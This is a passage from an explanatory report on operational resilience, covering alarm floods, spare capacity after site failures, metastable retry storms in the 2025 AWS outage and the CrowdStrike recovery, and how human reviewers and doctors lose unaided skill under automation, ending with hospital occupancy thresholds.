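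Withdrawal mainly fails when it comes too late. A suspended car still has to leave the street, and on the way to its depot it encounters the same dark signals and sends the same requests for help. The city's reports of stopped cars peaked after Waymo had suspended service, and some of the places the cars were supposed to return to had no power. An operator would do better to decide before a surge what queue length triggers a suspension and where cars can park nearby. For most operations, though, grouping and a sound default should be funded first, because they shrink the surge itself, which frees staff for unusual cases and makes withdrawal necessary less often.

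### Alarm floods

Refineries and chemical plants had this problem decades before robotaxis. When one pump trips, the pressures, flows and temperatures around it drift out of range, and each has its own alarm. A single fault can set off hundreds of alarms, which engineers call an alarm flood. The best-known British case is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven on 24 July 1994. The Health and Safety Executive investigated and found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before it, about one every two and a half seconds.

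Two widely used guides, the American standard ISA-18.2 and the British publication EEMUA 191, set limits on how many alarms one operator should have to handle. ISA-18.2 treats an average of one alarm every ten minutes as likely to be acceptable and two as about the most a person can manage. Ten or more in ten minutes is commonly taken as the start of a flood. Each operator at Milford Haven received alarms at about 12 times that rate. The limits are rules of thumb from industrial experience, not results of controlled trials.

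Plants respond to alarm floods mostly by reducing the number of alarms. They suppress alarms that follow from a fault the operator already knows about, which is a form of grouping. They also rely on automatic shutdown systems that act without waiting for the operator. Adding operators would help less than at a robotaxi desk, because they would all be trying to understand the same plant.

Robotaxi regulators could measure load as these guides do, per person and over the worst ten minutes. A company could report the largest number of requests per agent in any ten minutes of the year. That figure would have shown the strain on 20 December, which a ratio of 43 cars to one agent does not. The plants' limit itself would not suit robotaxis, since an agent may settle a question about a dark traffic signal in a minute, while a plant operator may need ten to work out why a pressure is rising.

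## Capacity to recover after a failure

When a site fails, the remaining sites have to carry its load, and when it comes back, the work that piled up still has to be done. The capacity needed is simple to calculate if the disruption ends when its cause does, but in large computer systems the disruption sometimes lasts hours longer.

### Losing one site

Suppose n equal sites share the work and each is busy for a fraction u of its capacity. If one fails, the other n − 1 have to do n × u sites' worth of work. They can manage only if n × u is no more than n − 1, which gives the rule

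normal load ≤ (n − 1) / n of total capacity

| Number of sites | Highest normal load | Capacity beyond what the work needs | Highest normal load that keeps the survivors at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 40% |
| 3 | 67% | 50% | 53% |
| 4 | 75% | 33% | 60% |

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computers in separate groups of data centres, which it calls Availability Zones. AWS's *Considerations when you configure zonal autoshift* gives the example of a customer who needs 30 servers and should run 15 in each of three zones, 45 in total, so that 30 remain if one zone fails.

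The rule ensures that the surviving sites can do the work, but not that they can do it promptly. At the limit they are 100% busy, and by the waiting formula their queues grow without end, so an operation where delay matters should use the last column. The rule uses the load in the busiest hour, since a site can fail then too. Spreading the work over more sites reduces the spare capacity needed, but a site will fail about twice as often with four equally reliable sites as with two.

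The surviving sites also have to be able to take over in practice. Aleksey Charapko's 2024 conference talk, *It is OK to be Metastable*, describes systems that "can safely tolerate failures, but cannot keep up with the load". A review team in another city can't take over either if it has free hours but no access to the files. The rule covers the loss of only one site at a time.

### Clearing the backlog

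If the whole operation stops, work keeps arriving at its normal rate. After an outage of T hours, the backlog would take u × T hours to clear at full capacity. But new work takes up a share u of that capacity, leaving only 1 − u for the backlog, so

time to clear = outage length × u / (1 − u)

For a two-hour outage this gives:

| Normal utilisation | Time to clear | Time to clear with 10% extra capacity |
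|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 80% | 8 hours | 5.3 hours |
| 90% | 18 hours | 9 hours |
| 95% | 38 hours | 12.7 hours |

At 95% of capacity, a case that arrives a day after the service resumes still waits 42 minutes because of the outage, if staff take cases in order. The last column shows that a small temporary increase in capacity helps most in operations that normally run closest to full. Adding 10% shortens recovery by 20 minutes for an operation at 50% of capacity and by more than a day for one at 95%.

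The formula assumes that nobody abandons their request. If a quarter of the customers give up during the outage, the operation at 80% catches up in six hours instead of eight, but the faster recovery is of little benefit if an abandoned request was an alarm. The formula also assumes that capacity returns in full. If only 90% of it comes back, the operation at 80% takes 16 hours to catch up, and the operation at 95% never catches up.

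Losing part of the capacity is far less damaging than losing all of it. Suppose three sites run at 80%, above the limit in the rule, and one fails for two hours. During the failure, the backlog grows at a rate of 13% of total capacity. Once the failed site returns, the three sites clear the backlog in an hour and 20 minutes, compared with eight hours if all three had stopped for the same two hours.

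### When the overload outlives its cause

The backlog formula works for an ordinary queue, which empties in time proportional to its length. The formula can be badly wrong if waiting creates more work, because the overload then sustains itself after its cause has gone. Engineers call this a metastable failure. Nathan Bronson and colleagues proposed a general framework for such failures in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), using examples from years of running large systems.

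The slides for a follow-up study, *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022), illustrate the process with an example. A system can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. Then another program on the same machines takes some of their computing power, and capacity drops to 600. Requests queue, and after a set time, the timeout, the programs that sent them stop waiting and send them again. This doubles the load to 1,400. When the interference ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but 1,400 requests still arrive every second. Requests keep timing out and senders keep retrying, so the overload continues without the interference that caused it.

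Much of the server's work is also useless. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the server spends time answering retries of requests it has already served.

Huang and colleagues give a condition under which a system is sure to recover:

normal load < capacity / largest possible amplification

Amplification here means the factor by which overload can multiply the original work or shrink capacity. In the example, every request is sent twice, so the safe load is 500 requests a second. An operation that looked only 70% busy was already above that. If senders may retry twice, the work can triple and the safe load is a third of capacity, and if they may retry without limit, no load is safe.

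Few operators would pay for that much idle machinery. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can answer 300 requests a second. Adding a cache, which stores recent answers and handles nine in ten requests, lets the system serve 3,000. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times the requests it can handle. Its answers time out, so none reach the cache to refill it. Keeping demand at 300 would remove the danger, but the system would then serve no more requests than it could without the cache.

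Researchers searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures, then added one from inside Twitter, making 22 at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of the public cases. The outages most commonly lasted four to ten hours, and one lasted over three days. At AWS, metastable failures caused at least four of 15 major outages in a decade. These cases show that the problem recurs in severe outages, but they give little indication of how often it occurs, because companies publish reports mainly on their worst failures and the researchers had to judge from sparse descriptions which ones qualified.

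At Twitter, the extra work was freeing memory. Longer queues used more memory, so the servers spent more time freeing it and less time handling requests, which made the queues longer still. During a test at peak load, engineers cut the load three times, but the success rate stayed below its target for many minutes, until they restarted the service.

### Why half-empty was not enough

Spare capacity by itself does not guarantee recovery. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that could handle ten requests a second and normally received five. Senders gave up waiting after five seconds and retried up to five times. The researchers raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned it to five. With a queue limit of 150 requests, the server had still not recovered when the simulation ended half an hour later, but it did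 recover when the limit was 35.

The timeout explains the difference. A request at the back of a queue of 150 waits 15 seconds, and its sender retries well before then. A request at the back of a queue of 35 waits 3.5 seconds and is answered before the timeout. The shorter queue turns away more requests during the surge, but almost every request it accepts is still worth processing. Without retries, the long queue would have emptied in 30 seconds.

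At higher utilisation, a smaller shock is enough to keep a server from recovering. Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, simulated a similar server at 95% load and doubled its traffic for 200 seconds. The queue of about 100 requests should have drained in another 200 seconds, but it was still full after 600. When they held arrivals to 80% of capacity after the spike, the server recovered quickly.

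That remedy is load shedding, which means deliberately refusing, delaying or simplifying some work so that the rest can be done safely. More than 55% of the incidents in Huang and colleagues' survey involved it directly. It is hard to know how much load to shed. In the first example, going back to 700 requests a second would not restore the system, because the load has to fall below 500 before the retries subside. Engineers who don't know the threshold tend to cut too little, wait, and cut again.

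Farahbakhsh and colleagues object that shedding work treats the symptom rather than the cause. In their model of a server at 86% load, the failure disappears if senders wait longer before each successive retry, or, without that added delay, if the server handles original requests before retries. They are probably right about design, since either change costs much less than doubling the machines. But an engineer needs to know where the feedback loop is before making either change, and often learns that only from the failure. Shedding work remains the practical remedy for an operation that is already stuck.

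People can get caught in the same loop. If a claimant who hears nothing for a fortnight submits the claim again, reviewers must open the duplicate and match it with the original, which lengthens the delay. Brooker (2021) criticises Bronson's paper for overstating its novelty, because people in health care and operations research already knew of such problems.

### Amazon's long morning

AWS had a failure of this kind in its Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025) gives the sequence of events in Pacific time.

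The fault began in the software that maintains the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. For safety, AWS ran three independent copies of the program that applied address changes. At 11:48 pm one copy, running late, overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set as out of date, which left DynamoDB without an address. The automation could not repair this, so engineers restored the addresses by hand at 2:25 am.

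EC2, the AWS service that rents out servers, uses a management system called DropletWorkflow Manager (DWFM) to hold a lease on each physical server. DWFM renews each lease every few minutes, which requires DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was down, the leases began to expire, and EC2 could not place new customers on a server without an active lease. When DynamoDB came back, DWFM tried to renew the leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that the attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says it had no established procedure for recovering from it.

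At 4:14 am, after trying other measures, engineers limited incoming work and began restarting some of the DWFM machines, which cleared their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28. The new servers then needed network settings, but the system that distributes them had also built up a backlog overnight, so customers could start servers that had no working connection. The delays lasted until 10:36. EC2 was fully normal at 1:50 pm, almost eleven and a half hours after engineers had fixed the original fault.

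DWFM appears to have collapsed. For almost two hours after the database returned, it was in AWS's words "unable to make forward progress", and it recovered after engineers reduced its work and cleared its queues. The length of the recovery doesn't prove a collapse, because by the backlog formula an operation that normally runs at 81% would also need about eleven and a half hours to recover from an outage of two hours and 37 minutes.

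AWS does not say how much load its systems faced or how much spare capacity they had. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* criticizes the summary for not addressing why the outage took so long to resolve, and mentions a claim in The Register that experienced staff had left. AWS's account neither confirms nor rules this out. A missing procedure would have delayed an experienced team as well as a new one.

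### Automatic recovery that uses up machines

Automation can also use up the spare capacity that recovery relies on, and people may not notice until it is gone. Later that morning, AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, began testing new servers whose network settings had not yet arrived. The tests failed, so the system took healthy servers out of service, then put them back after the next test. This switching overloaded the testing system, which delayed more tests and triggered an automatic shift of traffic away from whole zones. Applications whose remaining capacity could not carry the load had more connection errors, consistent with the site-loss rule. Engineers turned off the automatic shift at 9:36 am. AWS now plans to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove.

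Repairs also use capacity. Suppose three sites run at 60%, which is within the rule, and one fails. The other two are then 90% busy. If the automation responds by copying the lost site's data to them, and this takes another 15% of their capacity (an illustrative figure), their load rises to 105% of what they can handle. To leave room for the copying, the normal load would have to be below about 57%. A utilisation report from an ordinary week won't show the shortfall, because no data was being copied that week.

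An automatic repair may also depend on the thing that has failed. Redshift, AWS's data analysis service, replaces servers whose credentials have expired. It could not launch replacements that night, so the affected databases were left partly replaced and unusable. Engineers stopped the queue of replacements from growing at 6:45 am but did not finish the repairs until 4:05 the next morning.

### Forty thousand machines and too few hands

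People have to take over when automation can't finish a job. *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024) analysed 189 reports involving automation from a collection of more than 10,000 software incident reports. People had to intervene in 75% of those 189 cases. The share among all failures is probably much lower, because a fault that software repairs on its own seldom leads to a report.

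The failure of July 2024 shows what happens when nearly every repair needs a person. On 19 July the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update, and computers running Windows began crashing and restarting repeatedly. According to Nadeau's *Recent CrowdStrike outage*, it affected nearly 8.5 million devices, about 1% of all Microsoft systems. CrowdStrike issued a corrected file after only 79 minutes, according to *CrowdStrike failure*, but this mainly protected machines that had not yet received the faulty one. Some of the others needed a technician. A security specialist quoted by Fortune (2024) described having to walk to each machine and said disk encryption made it worse.

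Delta Air Lines said it had to reset 40,000 servers manually, according to ITPro's *Delta sues CrowdStrike for $500 million in damages*. In a regulatory filing described in Intelligize's *Delta Loudly Leads Companies Smarting from CrowdStrike Outage*, the airline reported 7,000 cancelled flights over five days and losses of roughly $500 million. Delta was seeking damages, so it had reason to give high figures, but manually resetting even a much smaller number of servers would have been a large job.

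If each reset took 15 minutes, 40,000 resets would take 10,000 hours of work. Working ten hours a day, 200 technicians would need five days, and 1,000 would need one. (The 15 minutes and the 200 technicians are illustrative.) Spare servers in a second data centre would not have helped if they had received the same update. Sending the update out in stages, as critics said CrowdStrike should have done, would have shortened the recovery far more than hiring more technicians. If a first stage had reached 1% of those servers, the same 200 technicians could have reset them in half an hour.

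### What to specify before the failure

A recovery plan should specify the order in which systems restart and how much work each may accept at once. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 machines need new leases, the manager can issue 100 a minute, and each attempt expires after 20 minutes. If the manager processes all the machines together, each lease takes 100 minutes and every attempt expires. If it processes them in groups of 1,000, each group takes ten minutes and the whole fleet recovers in 100 minutes. Caches should similarly refill under light traffic before the full load returns. AWS's engineers also removed their limits on EC2 requests gradually.

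The plan also needs a list of what to shed first. Duplicates and requests that nobody is waiting for can go first, then work that can wait until tomorrow. During the October outage, AWS held back background jobs on Lambda, its service for running short programs, to keep capacity for requests that needed an immediate answer. A robotaxi company might similarly withdraw part of its fleet early. The list is of little use without a rule for when to start shedding. Uber's *From static rate limiting to intelligent load management* reports that fixed limits on requests per second often acted too late or too early, because some requests are much heavier than others, and that the number of operations in progress can be a better signal. AWS plans to limit incoming work to some of its systems based on queue length.

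For manual work, the operation should specify how many people can start within the first hour and how many repairs each can complete per hour, including the time to walk to the machine, find the encryption key and check the repair. It should time this on real machines with the people who would do the work, since staff who have never done the task by hand will be slower. Multiplying the number of people by their hourly rate and the hours they can work gives the largest failure the team can repair within a day. If one update can break more machines than that, it should go out in smaller stages.

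Finally, the plan should list any capacity that has to be created during the failure. Launching replacement servers only when needed costs less than keeping them running, but AWS's *REL11-BP05 Use static stability to prevent bimodal behavior* (2022) warns that this is less effective when a whole zone fails. AWS's *Static stability* recommends having the extra servers in place beforehand, so that recovery does not depend on the system that launches them. AWS earns money from customers' idle servers, so its advice deserves some suspicion, but its own outage on 20 October supports it. Servers that were already running stayed healthy, while customers who tried to launch new ones got errors or machines without a connection until mid-morning. For the same reason, the plan should list temporary staff who don't yet have accounts, and encryption keys stored on a server that needs one of those keys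 to start.

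## Keeping people able to do the work without the automation

Staff can have accounts, encryption keys and free hours but still be little help in a failure, because software has done the job for years and they have forgotten how to do it. A staffing plan will still list them as a reserve. Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* how operators of automated plants lose the skills they need to take over.

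### Operators who used to be experienced

An experienced operator can move a process to a new level, such as a higher temperature, with a few adjustments, and it settles smoothly. A beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Physical skills fade without use, so someone who has spent years watching the automation may overshoot like a beginner. People usually take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. An operator whose skills have faded will also find it hard to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own corrections.

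The knowledge needed to diagnose a fault fades too. Bainbridge argued that people develop this knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, and that they recall it more easily the more often they use it. Losing it may be more serious for a review desk, where the work is nearly all judgement. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites research in which cognitive skills faded faster than physical ones. Similarly, airline pilots who relied on cockpit automation retained their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires.

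Practice does not solve every problem of a sudden takeover. Operators who ran a plant by hand used to come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. However skilled they are, someone who takes over from automation without warning has to act before they know this.

Bainbridge also noticed that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. A fallback test in the first year after automation can therefore give a misleadingly good result. Her paper is a short argument without measurements of how fast skills fade, so a manager cannot use it to decide how much practice is enough.

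### Why a better checker can leave people less able

Gan and Gan try to calculate how much practice and training an organisation should provide to support verification capacity, which is people's ability to detect a specified error without the automated checker. In their model, the checker sometimes fails. In each period, the organisation decides how much routine work to leave to people as practice and how much training to pay for. It knows that skill fades, bears the full cost of every missed error, and chooses the policy with the lowest total cost.

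They compare three organisations that differ only in the quality of the checker, after a long spell in which it has worked:

| Checker | Routine work kept as practice | Errors caught while it works | Caught when it first fails | Caught 5 periods later | Caught 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
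| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

In a simulation with invented settings, an organisation with the best checker keeps no routine practice, and when the checker fails, its people catch little more than the 12.6% that untrained people would.

The cause is diminishing returns. By the paper's formula, giving untrained reviewers one unit of skill raises detection by more than 11 percentage points when they work with the weakest checker. With the best checker, the same unit adds about a quarter of a point, because hardly any errors are left to find. With no checker, it would add 17 points, but the organisation gets that benefit only during a failure.

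Spare staff time is a poor substitute for missing skill. Suppose several people read every case and any one of them can stop it. Each catches 21.5% of errors and wrongly stops 5% of sound cases. Even if they make their mistakes independently, it takes six of them to catch at least 75% of errors, and together those six stop more than a quarter of the sound cases.

The organisation with the best checker has not made a mistake by its own standard. Over a long history that includes failures, it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker. During failures, however, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. A manager who cares about performance during failures therefore has to set a separate minimum for it. In the illustration, requiring that people always be able to catch at least half of the errors unaided adds about 15% to the costs of the organisation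 with the best checker. It adds nothing to the costs of the other two, which already meet the requirement.

The result is worse if someone else bears most of the harm. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm keeps so little skill that its people catch 23% of errors instead of 50% when the checker first fails.

Spare hours do help in one way, by letting reviewers be more suspicious while the checker is down. If they stop 20% of sound cases instead of 5%, the least practised team catches 50.6% of errors at the start of a failure instead of 21.5%. On the review desk with 2,000 decisions a day, of which 100 are wrong, this adds 285 false alarms a day. If each takes an extra 15 minutes to write up, the desk needs another 71 hours of work a day.

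The model's main result depends on the checker being a substitute for the person, but some tools make an expert's judgement more valuable. The result can also reverse when the checker is weak and reviewers are allowed to stop only a very small share of sound cases. The paper has no field data on whether organisations with better checkers cut practice in this way.

### Training that arrives too late

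An organisation might plan to retrain people after the checker fails. Gan and Gan calculate what this requires, and unlike the previous result, their calculation does not depend on how the organisation weighs its costs.

Call the skill needed to meet the detection target 1. Suppose that people lose 10% of their skill each period and that training begun when the checker fails first helps four periods later. Existing skill must then cover the period of the failure and the next three. A team that starts at exactly 1 falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729, and so misses the target from the second period onwards. To have 1 left in the fourth period, it must start at

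1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

With an eight-period lag, the team would have to start at 2.09. With the original lag but a loss of 20% per period, it would have to start at 1.95. These figures refer to skill in detecting errors, so an organisation cannot meet them by hiring 37% more people who lack that skill.

The requirement is lower if trainees are already due to finish during the failure, or if checking by hand keeps people's skills from fading. It covers only the periods the failure lasts. The 10% and the four periods are hypothetical, and each operation has to work out its own figures.

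### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The closest real-world evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths, then used it on some days and not others. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

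The study was observational, and the mix of patients may have changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from the waiting list, and they did almost twice as many diagnostic examinations in the second period. Doctors using the AI in that period found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first. That difference could be chance, but it would also fit if the later patients had fewer adenomas. The fall in detection was largest at the centres with the highest initial rates, which the researchers say may be regression to the mean.

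It is also unclear whether the doctors lost skill. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced people are unlikely to change much in a few months. They use this argument to rule out an unrelated drift over time, but it counts equally against rapid deskilling. They suspect that relying on the AI made doctors less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the remedy may be different, since concentration might return within days, whereas doctors who had lost skill would need retraining. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall.

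Later evidence is more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. (Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.) The researchers measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before and 27.2% after. The range of uncertainty includes a modest decline, but not one as large as the Polish estimate. Among inexperienced doctors, the share was 31.9% before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% after. The difference between before and after was not significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The result for inexperienced doctors is weaker because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

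Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, because they tested doctors after removing the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. This is reassuring for a planned return to manual work, but less so for a sudden failure, which happens while people are still using the automation routinely, as the Polish doctors were.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, also found no decline in unaided detection over three years at one centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms. The doctors also gained three years' experience, which could have hidden a loss. In their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the researchers accept that unmeasured differences between the patient groups probably affected some of their results, and say that studies of deskilling differ too much for a definite conclusion.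 In both this study and the Polish one, doctors still did about half of the examinations without AI after it was introduced, so neither study shows what happens when doctors stop practising unaided detection altogether.

### Minimum practice in law

Some regulators already require regular practice, without waiting for better evidence. In the United States, according to Gan and Gan, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role every calendar quarter to stay active, a little over a tenth of full-time hours. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Every year, operators also take an operating test and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. An airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days.

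Some evidence supports rules requiring recent practice. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach better than total experience did. But pilots who fly regularly may still do little manual flying. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to include more manual flight in their operations and training, but a government audit three years later found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew manually. A practice rule for automated work should therefore count unaided work separately from time on the job.

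### Spending spare hours on practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. She expected some managers to find this laughable, and said they must then provide simulators instead. A review desk can do the equivalent by hiding the software's recommendation on a few real cases until the reviewer has written down a decision and the reasons. Comparing the two answers gives the reviewer feedback, and a colleague can settle disagreements, since the software may be wrong.

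Practising without the automation need not take much time. The 36 reviewers who handle 2,000 six-minute cases a day have about 52 spare hours between them. If an unaided case takes 12 minutes instead of six (an illustrative figure), having each reviewer do two of their daily cases unaided adds 7.2 hours of work a day and raises utilisation from 79% to 82%. Reviewers can postpone practice during a surge, but a quarterly minimum is useful because it limits how long they can keep postponing it.

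Real cases rarely include the failures that matter most, so people also need simulation. A simple simulator is enough to teach how a process behaves, but training fast reactions requires a realistic one. For a claims desk, a set of old files with the software's notes removed may be enough. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge recommended training in general strategies, using rare events that the trainer knows about and the trainee does not. She thought it made little sense to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation.

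### Course hours and clicks

Organisations often record training hours and completed reviews because both are easy to count, but neither shows that anyone can find an error. Bainbridge expected people to understand and remember little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. She also described operators whose managers made them keep a log to hold their attention, and pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Clicks on "approve" are even weaker evidence, because counting them would suggest that Cigna's doctors had plenty of practice.

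### Testing people without the checker

A direct test gives people cases with known errors, mixed with cases that someone has verified as sound, and takes the checker away. The planted faults described earlier test whether people stay attentive while the automation runs, whereas this shows what they can do alone. The organisation must record false alarms as well as catches, since a reviewer who rejects everything misses nothing. Signal detection theory combines the two in one score:

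d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound cases wrongly stopped)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A team that catches 50% of errors and stops 5% of sound cases scores 1.65. A team that catches 70% of errors but stops 30% of sound cases scores only 1.05, so it is worse at telling errors from sound cases even though it catches more errors. Catching 90% of errors while stopping 5% of sound cases would require a score of 2.93.

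The test has to be fairly large. Even with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, a score near 1.65 has a standard error of about 0.25. At 12 minutes a case, one person would need 40 hours to complete the test. If the aim is to measure the team as a whole, a team of 36 could divide the cases and spend little more than an hour each. The cases should resemble those that people would face in a failure, including unfamiliar ones if the checker is likely to fail because the work has changed. The score will still cover only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

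Running the checker alone on the same cases is also useful, because a drop in its score on new cases can reveal a failure that triggered no alarm. If people using the checker do worse than its score and their own unaided score would predict, they may be deferring to it, or they and the checker may be relying on the same evidence.

Repeating the test shows how quickly skill fades, which the training example set at 10%. A single pair of 200-case tests cannot detect a loss of 15%, so the organisation needs longer intervals between tests, more cases or results pooled from several teams. The time trainees take to reach the required standard gives a cautious estimate of the training lag. A reviewer who falls below that standard can return to unaided work under supervision, as reactor operators do.

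## Choosing how much spare capacity to hold, and in what form

The square-root rule gives a margin for ordinary variation in demand, and regular practice keeps people able to use that margin. Any further reserve costs money every hour, though it is needed only occasionally. How much to hold depends on how much harm a shortage does. The best measurements of that harm come from hospitals, where researchers can compare deaths at high and low occupancy.

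### German wards above 92.5%

In *Stress on the Ward* (2013), Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes analysed the records of 82,280 patients in 83 German hospitals. All had one of six conditions with a high risk of death, such as a heart attack, a stroke or pneumonia. They followed each patient for up to seven days after the day of admission and noted the highest occupancy the patient's department had reached so far during the stay. They chose the highest figure because a lapse on a crowded day may not cause a death until days later.

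Occupancy made no detectable difference to the risk of death until it reached a tipping point of 92.5% (95% confidence interval 88.9% to 96.0%), above which the risk climbed steeply. In the model, occupancy above the tipping point accounts for 78 of the 4,247 deaths, or less than 2%. However, only 17% of patients experienced a day above the tipping point, and among them high occupancy accounts for one death in seven.

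The waiting formula has no such threshold. Kuntz and colleagues explain the threshold by what people do as a ward fills. Hospitals typically plan for an average occupancy of 85% to 90%, so a moderate peak first uses up empty beds. Managers then ask for overtime, hire temporary nurses and cancel planned operations. Doctors and nurses work harder and put the sickest patients first. Until these buffers run out, they protect the patients most at risk. Staff then cut corners even with very ill patients, and stress impairs their memory and attention, so they make more mistakes. Other studies support the individual steps, but the researchers had no daily staffing figures and could not observe the sequence in the hospitals they studied.

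Early discharge could produce the same pattern without harming anyone. Suppose a ward has 100 patients, five of whom are going to die. If doctors make room by sending the 20 healthiest home, the same five patients die, but they are now five out of 80, so the ward's death rate rises from 5% to 6.25%.

The researchers dealt with this in two ways. First, they kept discharged patients in the data until the seventh day and counted them as survivors, which in the example brings the rate back to 5%. Second, they modelled discharge and death together, so that signs of illness missing from the records could influence both. This works best with variables that affect discharge but not death, and they used Sundays, when few patients go home, and the rate at which the department was discharging its other patients. The second method put the tipping point at 92.4%, almost the same. It assumes that neither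 variable affects a patient's own risk of dying, which cannot be tested with the data.

### What flexible and pooled beds would save

Kuntz and colleagues then estimated that adding 1% to the hospitals' capacity would have prevented 21 of the 78 deaths. The extra capacity would cost €30.4 million a year with permanent doctors and nurses. It would cost €17.4 million, or 43% less, if the hospitals kept the extra beds ready but staffed them only when occupancy passed the tipping point. The cost per death avoided would fall from €1.37 million to €0.79 million.

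The whole saving comes from doctors' and nurses' pay, because departments were above the tipping point on only 4% of days. Beds, support services and overheads cost €16.6 million either way. In a review team, where staff make up most of the cost, the possible saving is larger. However, the estimate assumes that qualified staff turn up on exactly the right days, and it lists no payment for keeping them available.

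Pooling means that nearby hospitals share capacity by moving patients or staff. The researchers grouped hospitals less than 30 km apart into clusters and recalculated occupancy as if each cluster were one hospital. With no extra beds, the number of patients exposed to occupancy above the tipping point fell from 14,321 to 10,114, and predicted deaths from high occupancy fell by 34%. This reduction depends on the tipping point, because if risk rose in a straight line with occupancy, moving a patient from a full hospital to a quieter one would only move the risk. The figure leaves out the cost of transporting patients, and hospitals that compete may not want to cooperate.

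### Smaller hospitals and lower thresholds

In a University of Basel study, *The effect of time-varying capacity utilization on 14-day in-hospital mortality* (2022), Sharma, Moffa and colleagues object that one threshold cannot suit hospitals of very different sizes. They analysed 1.15 million cases from 102 Swiss hospitals and gave each hospital its own threshold. Each additional day above it raised the odds of dying within 14 days by about 2%. Five such days would raise the odds by about 8%, whereas the German figure of one death in seven implies an increase in risk of about 17%. A smaller effect is unsurprising because the Swiss study covered all kinds of inpatients and counted milder crowding.

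The thresholds ranged from 42.1% in one small hospital to 95.9% in one university hospital. *Excessive bed occupancy in hospitals leads to rising mortality*, the university's summary by Niggli, concludes that smaller hospitals reach their limit much earlier. That result comes partly from the method, because the researchers set each threshold at the occupancy that the hospital reached or exceeded on its busiest 15% of days. *INVEstigating Safety Tipping points in Swiss hospitals*, the thesis behind the study (Sharma, 2021), reports that small hospitals were on average only 58% full. A hospital like that will usually have a low threshold whether or not its patients are in danger at that occupancy. The researchers found that the 15% cut-off fitted better than the others they tried, but they tested it on all the hospitals together, so the 42.1% is not a measured danger point for that one hospital.

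There is still good reason to expect small hospitals to run short sooner. *Variation of Daily Care Demand in Swiss General Hospitals* reports that their occupancy could swing from almost nothing to full within a year, while Niggli notes that the number of doctors and nurses stays fairly stable. A hospital can use only the beds it can staff, so one staffed for its average occupancy of 58% can run out of nurses while a quarter of its beds are empty.

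### What carries over to automated work

The 92.5% figure can't be used as a target for how busy to keep reviewers. Both studies measured occupancy against the busiest day in the records, because the number of usable beds was not available, so 92.5% means that a department was close to its own record, not that 92.5% of its beds were in use.

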